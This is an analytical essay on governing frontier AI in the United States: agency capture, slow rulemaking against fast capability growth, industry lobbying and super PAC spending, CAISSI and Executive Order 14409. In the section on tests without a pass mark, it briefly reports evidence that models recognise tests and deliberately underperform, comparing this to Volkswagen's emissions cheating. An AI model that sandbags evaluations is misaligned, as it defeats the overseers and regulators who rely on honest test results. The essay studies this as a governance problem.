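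Layoffs cut the FDA's workforce by nearly 20 percent, according to Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026), though Congress blocked most of a proposed $400 million budget cut. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and that drug developers were finding it harder to deal with. A shortage of reviewers can cause both errors, since the remaining staff must either take longer to review a good drug or review a dangerous one less carefully.

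The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026 after a series of scientific disputes, firings and leaks. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reports that the next acting head, Kyle Diamantas, was a lawyer and a friend of the president's eldest son. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that Diamantas reversed some of Makary's policies, and that FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before a panel met to discuss peptide drugs.

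President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner but withdrew the nomination in November as Senate support wavered. On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as the new acting head. Acting heads can usually serve only about seven months, which gives them little time to build a reputation for independence.

Brenner had already taken part in two disputed decisions as a senior FDA official. In April 2025 she told vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency approved the vaccine a month later with unusual restrictions. She also helped run a programme that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA has quietly shelved the programme.

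A general bias for or against caution cannot explain both the delay and the faster reviews. Both look more like political capture. Some of the favoured drugs may well have deserved a fast review, but doctors and patients now have less reason to assume that the decisions were based on scientific evidence.

### Which errors are likely

Officials who can refuse approval tend to be too strict when the public can see only the harm they allow. Organised patients can make them too lenient instead. In the earlier example, if officials gave a lost benefit five times its real weight and harm its real weight, the threshold would rise from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

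Officials also escape blame for harm that is hard to trace. Doctors linked thalidomide to deformed limbs because such births are otherwise very rare. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, caused heart attacks, which are common anyway. The FDA scientist David Graham and co-authors estimated that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States by the time its maker withdrew it in 2004.

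A regulator is thus most likely to wrongly approve a drug when patients or companies press hard for it and its harm is slow to appear or resembles ordinary illness. It is most likely to wrongly refuse a drug when few people know that the drug would help them. Evidence of a wrongful approval builds up as patients take the drug, although the FDA took more than five years to remove the sentence about abuse from OxyContin's label. When the FDA wrongly refuses a drug, no such evidence appears unless another country approves it.

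## How far the record of other agencies carries over to AI

OxyContin was the same drug in 2001 as in 1995, so the evidence the FDA had slowly gathered still applied when the agency corrected the label. But developers often replace a frontier AI model within months, and evidence about the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Most of AI's other differences from aircraft, reactors and medicines are reasons to expect less of an AI regulator than of earlier agencies, but a few are reasons to expect more.

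### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

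Estimates of how long American agencies take to make a rule vary widely. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average and nearly 14 at most. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days and argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. That median counts from the agency's first published notice, so it leaves out the drafting beforehand.

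At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about 13-fold in 401 days and about 10,000-fold in four years. The four-year figure is not a sensible forecast, since it would turn a 27-hour horizon into well over a century of work, but it shows that an agency can assume little about the models its rule will govern. A new drug, by contrast, spends five to ten years in trials.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that the horizons themselves were less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold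 error would be about five doublings, giving regulators an extra 18 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would give them longer.

The speed of AI progress mainly threatens a regulator's competence, and the threat depends on how legislators write the law. A ban on releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen doesn't go out of date when models improve, though the test for such help might. An agency that can act on individual products also doesn't need a new rule for each new problem. The FAA, for example, issued its emergency directive on the 737 MAX nine days after the first crash.

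### From a discovery to an enforceable rule

Suppose Congress has created an AI agency with ordinary rulemaking powers, and on 4 January 2027 an outside tester finds that a public model can break into water plants' control systems without human help. The timetable below allows 30 days for the tester and developer to dispute the result and six months for the agency to repeat the test and draft a rule. It then uses Cato's median, the shortest of the estimates above. The last column starts at 27 hours and applies METR's growth rate.

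| Date | Event | Time horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Tester finds the capability | 27 hours |
| 3 February 2027 | Tester and developer finish arguing over the result | 33 hours |
| 3 August 2027 | Agency publishes a proposed rule | about 100 hours |
| 7 September 2028 | Agency publishes the final rule | about 1,300 hours |
| 6 November 2028 | Rule takes effect | about 1,900 hours |

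By then the best models could do tasks that take a person most of a year, and the rule would address a danger that testers found in a model six doublings earlier. That model's developer might have fixed the problem within days, but the rule would still matter for developers who hadn't, and for later models.

The rule would also take effect the day before a presidential election. Under the Congressional Review Act, the next Congress could probably cancel a rule this recent by simple majorities, if the president agreed. A lawsuit could delay the rule further.

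The agency might go faster by skipping public comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies still do this when they find "good cause". The agency might then issue the final rule in August 2027, when it would otherwise only have proposed it, but a developer could ask a judge to throw the rule out for lack of good cause. If the agency did nothing, courts probably wouldn't hurry it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that judges hesitate to force an agency to act unless Congress has set a deadline.

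In reality the process would stall much earlier. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to take enforcement action in response. Mehta argues that researchers have built many tools for finding dangerous capabilities but far fewer for making sure somebody acts on the findings. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its review.

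### Tests without a pass mark

The FDA can judge a drug trial against a familiar statistical standard, even if that standard is wrong for some diseases. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, and its tests become too easy as models improve. METR (2026) wrote in January that its task suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Mehta also cites evidence that models can recognise some tests and deliberately underperform on them.

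Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. They knew the limit and could measure the same gas in the lab and on the road, but an AI tester may not know which dangerous ability to look for.

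Companies fill part of this gap with their own tests. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies' evaluation frameworks and safety techniques also serve to influence the law. Even if a company's test is the best available, it may direct officials toward the dangers that the company handles well. The lack of an agreed pass mark also makes bias harder to detect, because an official who wants to favour a developer can approve a doubtful model without breaking any standard.

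### Access, computing power and pay

Even a well-qualified assessor may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually good access to the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. A law could give a public agency the evidence and still leave it unable to explain its decision to the public.

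Mehta suggests weighting each hour of testing by the tester's access. An hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts as 1, and an hour of sending it questions through an ordinary connection counts as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of questions equal 200 hours of full access. These weights are illustrative guesses, but the basic idea is sound because a regulator can report many hours of testing and still have seen little of the model.

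Testers who run a model on its developer's machines also need the developer's permission to test more or faster. An agency could rent its own computing power, but two of the main sellers are Google, which builds frontier models, and Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Low pay makes it hard for agencies to hire people who could do the testing. In 2025 the top salary on the main US civil service pay scale was $195,200. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times as much before counting salary. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a GAO finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and pay too low to compete. Agencies have always lost engineers to industry, but the pay gap has seldom been this wide. Some experts will accept much less money to serve the public,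 though an agency that depends on them may struggle to replace them when they leave.

Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that understaffed agencies become dependent on companies for information. Companies can then gain influence by flooding officials with material or by showing them only what suits the company, which is known as information capture. Borrowing a company's engineers for a year brings in knowledge, but the agency may be just as dependent after they leave.

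### Few developers, visible buildings

American workplace safety agencies have fewer than 2,000 inspectors for more than eight million worksites. An AI agency could keep a permanent team at every frontier developer and compare the developers' practices in detail. A developer might also report a rival that was breaking the rules.

The small number of developers makes it easier for them to organise politically, as Olson's argument implies, and makes each company harder to punish. A city can close one restaurant with little effect on where people can eat, while shutting down a leading developer could disrupt thousands of businesses and perhaps the government.

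Many more companies adapt frontier models than build them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study how rules affect both groups. If a regulator sets badly designed minimum requirements for the companies that adapt a model, its original developer may spend less on safety and rely on those companies to make up the difference. Overall safety can then be lower than it would have been without the rule. Better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both groups better off. An agency that inspected only the few large developers would miss how the companies adapting their models affect safety.

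Governments can find the buildings where developers train the largest models, because they are hard to hide. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had applied for permits for 15. But a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing, and a finished model can run elsewhere. Better training methods also reduce the size of the site a developer needs. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computing power required to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that needed 100,000 chips to train a model would need about 1,600 to match its performance four years later.

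### Civil and military uses

The FAA approves airliners, while the armed forces approve their own fighter jets. AI is harder to divide this way, because a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. A government that tests such a model for safety may also want to use it.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both made nuclear weapons and regulated power plants. In the 1950s its officials assured people near the Nevada test site that fallout posed no danger. Congress apologised to the victims in 1990 and offered them compensation. An AI agency could likewise keep a dangerous result secret to protect the public, to preserve a military advantage or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why.

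Military involvement can help safety in some ways. Security officials may have expertise and equipment that a civilian agency lacks, and a company may find their warnings harder to ignore. But military involvement also makes the agency's aims less certain, and when evidence is classified, it is harder for outsiders to alert Congress to problems, as Congress usually relies on them to do.

### Learning without repeated accidents

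Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from each crash how to prevent others. If each investigation had cut the risk by a tenth, the 39-fold fall in passenger deaths would have taken about 35 crashes. A regulator can't rely on learning from accidents if a single one might kill millions of people or leave humans unable to regain control of an AI system. It has to be right before the first accident, when the evidence is weakest. Dickinson prefers to leave new technologies mostly to general laws that judges adapt case by case. This may work well for defamation or online fraud, where a court can compensate the victim, but it doesn't help with irreparable harm.

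Not every AI harm is of this kind, and smaller incidents may come before a disaster, as they did before the MAX crashes and Three Mile Island. If companies had to report failed attacks and attempts by models to evade their safeguards, an agency could learn a good deal from them.

The ability to correct a mistake also depends on how a developer releases a model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, faster than an airline can ground a fleet. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and no agency can recall them. Wrongly approving a model is therefore much more serious if its weights are published.

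### AI tools for the regulator

An AI regulator could use the technology it oversees to inspect companies, which an aviation regulator cannot do with aeroplanes. Models can search millions of internal documents, check a company's code and compare the reports it files with different agencies. Even much simpler machine learning could have helped OSHA choose better which workplaces to inspect.

Current models help less with the hardest part of the job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, a regulator could probably use models more easily to run and check tests than to decide what to test, though this may change quickly.

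AI could also speed up rulemaking. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. But agencies often allow 60 days for comments, and a major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. Those 120 days alone are longer than METR's doubling time, and shortening these periods would give citizens less time to object.

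The tools also make the agency dependent in a new way on the companies it would regulate, since those companies make the best ones. Officials could reduce the risk by checking one developer's model with a competitor's, but this would not help much if both companies would benefit from a weak rule.

### Metcalf's argument about capture

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, meaning here that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson, who relies on Metcalf's paper, argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI especially susceptible.

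Rapid innovation makes regulatory capture easier because officials whose knowledge is out of date have to rely on companies for information. It can also make capture less rewarding, because the benefits of a favourable rule may not last. The airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected kept their advantage for decades, but a rule written around today's leading AI models might benefit a competitor instead within two years. Developers would then gain more from lasting influence over the agency than from any single rule.

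The premise about information is stronger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. Drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, but the FDA has refused to approve many of those products. It can refuse because the company must supply the evidence and the agency's reviewers can analyse it. Unequal information is therefore most dangerous where the law doesn't require disclosure or the agency can't afford experts to analyse what is disclosed.

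Dickinson uses California's 2018 privacy law to illustrate the effect of concentrated resources. Legislators hurried to pass it before voters could adopt a stricter measure by ballot, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. But in 2020, Californians voted to strengthen the law and create an agency to enforce it. A few rich companies have more money for lobbying than scattered citizens do, but they are also an obvious target for a campaign.

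Supporters of Metcalf's conclusion often add the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere warnings could help large developers obtain rules that burden their rivals. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, replies that not every safety rule is capture and that challengers to the largest companies were also asking for government action. The model by Laufer and colleagues implies that a rule can also reduce safety without any lobbying, if officials design it badly.

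Metcalf's premises make capture more likely, but they don't show how likely it is or which way it would push the rules. A developer with the money and knowledge to shape a licensing law in its favour could instead use them to prevent any law from passing. This would leave the public unprotected, but it would not be capture by Metcalf's definition, because the company would have no regulation to exploit.

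## Studies of industry influence on AI rules

The AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 mostly expected companies to use their influence to weaken or prevent regulation. The possibility that companies would use rules against their competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One thought developers didn't yet have a profitable business to protect, and the other thought a licence would hardly matter to a rival that could already afford a billion-dollar training run. The first reason is weaker now that the leading developers have large revenues.

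Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little policy to capture.

The researchers showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI:

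| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Companies set the agenda by influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. For example, they told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also published voluntary safety policies, which some experts feared would become the starting point for any law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

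These counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any policy. A channel that works in private may score low because few outsiders see it. Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in government, both as congressional staff. The ranking is also out of date, because donations came up in only four interviews but have since become far more important.

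### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture by industry, such as lobbying, private meetings and retaliation against whistleblowers. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was evading existing law, for example on privacy or copyright.

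The share of articles in which lobbying appeared depends heavily on where the researchers looked, so it does not measure how common capture is. They took 25 articles from a collection that experts had shared with one another because the articles concerned AI regulation and influence on it. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group (about ten articles) and 3 percent of the second (about two), or 12 percent of the whole sample. If the researchers had taken 50 articles from each source and found lobbying at the same rates, the figure would have been about 21 percent.

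Even a random sample of news would measure only what journalists report, which can include dozens of articles about one scandal and none about a successful private meeting.

Many of the mechanisms also don't meet Wei and colleagues' two-part definition of capture, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest. The list includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining publicly about unfair rules, and a company can do both without changing any policy. This helps explain why the researchers found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

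Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to develop a new list, but another pair of readers might have reached quite different totals.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, so their call to treat capture as an emergency needs other evidence. The study is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should check. For example, it found ten reports of people moving between government and industry, including four in which a public official still owned part of a company while in office.

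### Who brings the evidence

Companies might also flood officials with technical material when agencies invite written comments. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

They had started with 13,698 comments, but left out duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which excluded most comments from individuals. They then compared different kinds of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant. Their estimates imply roughly these numbers of citations in a comment of typical length:

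| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

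Comparing comments of equal length could hide flooding, which depends on total volume. If a company submits 40 pages with 20 citations and a charity submits five pages with ten, the charity cites four times as much per page, but the company gives officials twice as many sources to check. Businesses submitted more of the comments in the study than any other group, but they don't seem to have dominated the research that agencies received. Business comments cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 in comments from civil society groups and 1,146 in those from universities.

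The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence through public comments, a problem mentioned in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews. It doesn't weaken the more common worry that companies withhold information, because a developer can leave alarming test results out of its comment, which will then contain fewer citations.

Counting citations also doesn't show who paid for the research. In ten of the 2024 interviews, experts worried about industry influence on academics, many of whom depend on companies for money or computing power. A university's comment that cites many research articles might still reflect that influence. Tran and colleagues don't know whether any of the evidence changed an official's mind, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

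### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provided for a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. Companies had already lobbied over the Act itself. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen its exemption for open-source models and raise the computing-power threshold for stricter duties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In 2023, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

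Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that model developers had attended their own workshops with the lead drafters, while civil society groups had much less access. The Commission had reason to consult developers closely, since they would have to follow the code, but the people it was meant to protect also had a stake in it.

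Birhane and colleagues, relying on other researchers, write that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. This describes the third draft, from March 2025, fairly well. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks developers had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider.

The final code, published in July 2025, partly reversed this. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of them, but these developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other serious dangers.

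OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. The signatures could mean that the code was too easy or that it was workable. There is good evidence that companies wanted a lighter code and had better access than their critics. By Carpenter's standard of proof, a charge of capture would also require evidence that the drafters would have kept the stronger protections without industry influence, and nobody has published any.

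### Lobbying and campaign money

Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 that year to about $3 million in 2025, when Anthropic spent a similar amount. These totals don't show what the companies asked for, and the two have often wanted different things.

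The difference was much clearer in the 2026 congressional elections, because donors linked to the two companies paid for opposing campaigns. The money went mostly through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

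The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard, which would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the network's promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China gain "global AI superiority". Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described the same arguments two years earlier.

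The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to it. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for other expenses and save other donations for campaigns.

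Neither network got much for its money in the closest races. These are some of the results that Sataua collected:

| Race | Network and position | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | about $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
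| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI safety, so his defeat looked like a victory for Leading the Future. But Stan points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, the money itself became an issue when Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, probably more because their party had a bad year than because of voters' views on AI.

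The networks' overall record looks better. According to a CNBC report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, and two had not yet faced voters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that such figures mislead because a group can improve its record by giving small sums to people who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

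Money spent on a safe seat can still buy goodwill, and some members of Congress may avoid becoming targets by staying quiet about AI. Election results don't reveal either effect. The networks' support also doesn't always show where a candidate stands. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that three Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation.

The 2026 results suggest that large donations can't easily overcome an unfavourable public mood and may make it worse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But an agency's technical rules usually attract far less attention than a Senate race, so industry may have more success influencing them.

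### Who would gain from a licence

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also urged senators not to burden smaller companies. The following month, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen cast AI executives who wanted such rules as the bootleggers of Yandle's theory, seeking protection from start-ups and open-source models.

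R Street has since made this argument more fully. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under this much pressure have a strong motive to seek government protection.

How much a licence would protect the leading developers depends on its design. A $5 million licence would add half a percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but it would use up half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. If the law covered only developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model, the start-up would pay nothing. The licence could still protect the leaders from their nearest rivals, for whom its cost might matter more.

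OpenAI's later conduct doesn't look like a campaign for a licence to keep out rivals, since a company that wanted one would probably have kept asking for it. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's strictest category. In 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill, preferring federal rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The Brockmans' donations then supported a network that wants light regulation. Altman may have meant the 2023 proposal sincerely and changed position later, or he may have asked for an agency because Congress was unlikely to create one.

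The experts who feared weak rules in 2024 have therefore been more accurate about OpenAI than Andreessen was. But R Street's argument could become more relevant if a licensing law began to look inevitable. Companies that had fought the law would then have good reason to help write it and to ask for terms that favored them over their rivals.

Anthropic fits the bootlegger theory better, since it is a leading developer that pays for campaigns in favour of stricter rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend as much on compliance, and this motive could apply to Anthropic. Yet the New York law that Bores co-wrote applies only to the largest developers, so it does little to keep out start-ups. Backing a rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost its competitors would be stronger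 evidence of public spirit.

Accusations of capture can also serve the people who make them. Wei and colleagues include Andreessen's among those that seem self-serving, and his firm invests in AI companies that strict rules could hurt. After warning that big companies would use the government to protect their profits, he helped fund one of the largest political campaigns the AI industry has run. That is a good reason to doubt his motive, but it doesn't make the warning false. A licence that only the biggest developers could afford would be a bad rule even if the first person to say so had invested in their rivals.

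## AI oversight in the United States since 2025

No American developer needs a federal licence to release a frontier model, so there is no licensing agency for the industry to capture. The federal government has a small office that tests models when their developers agree, and it asks companies, through an executive order, to show their models to security agencies. In 2026 it also used its older powers over both military purchasing and exports against one developer. The main binding rules written for frontier AI come from California and New York.

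### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also maintains the country's standards for weights and measures. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

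In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to test whether models could help with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The office therefore had to look for faults in American models while defending their makers abroad. This was a milder form of the conflict at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

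CAISI's best-known public report, from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack. The findings may well be right, but they also suited a department that promotes American business. A better test of CAISI's independence would be whether it published an equally unflattering report on an American model.

The office got its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in 2026. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports.

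CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. At OpenAI's 2025 average, $10 million would cover stock awards for fewer than seven employees. CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A director who stays for three months can hardly build the kind of reputation that has helped the FDA resist pressure, though none of this proves that anyone punished the office for its findings.

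The public reports then stopped. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that CAISI would continue testing models but might not be able to publish its findings. By August, members of Congress were asking why no more reports had appeared. OpenAI had by then urged the government to give the office more money and support, so the company does not seem to have wanted it to weaken. A company might sincerely want a competent government tester, but it might also prefer voluntary testing to a regulator with the power to stop it.

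### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI, so the account has not been confirmed on the record.

Critics of the change fear that the White House will politicise judgments about dangers such as bioweapons, or soften the findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give a tiny office more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument has some merit, because a warning from an obscure part of the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, while one that reaches the president's staff might lead to action the same day.

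The White House already controlled CAISI's leadership before *Slaughter*, so the informal arrangement mainly makes that control harder to see. Congress can summon a commerce secretary who suppresses a test result to explain the decision, but a phone call from a White House aide may leave no record. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department but not White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

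If the supporters are right, CAISI's budget should grow, and companies and agencies should start to act on its warnings. A continued lack of public reports would fit the critics' account better, although some results are too dangerous to publish under any administration.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump reportedly abandoned the May 2026 version of his AI order after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). In June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

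The order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered.

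If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These could include banks, hospitals and utilities that want to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. The order would not oblige the developer to delay that release if government testers found something alarming.

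The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. The order provides no new money, does not mention CAISI, and gives NIST only a consulting role, although NIST staff were testing frontier models before the order was issued.

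Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a bank whose competitors have to wait.

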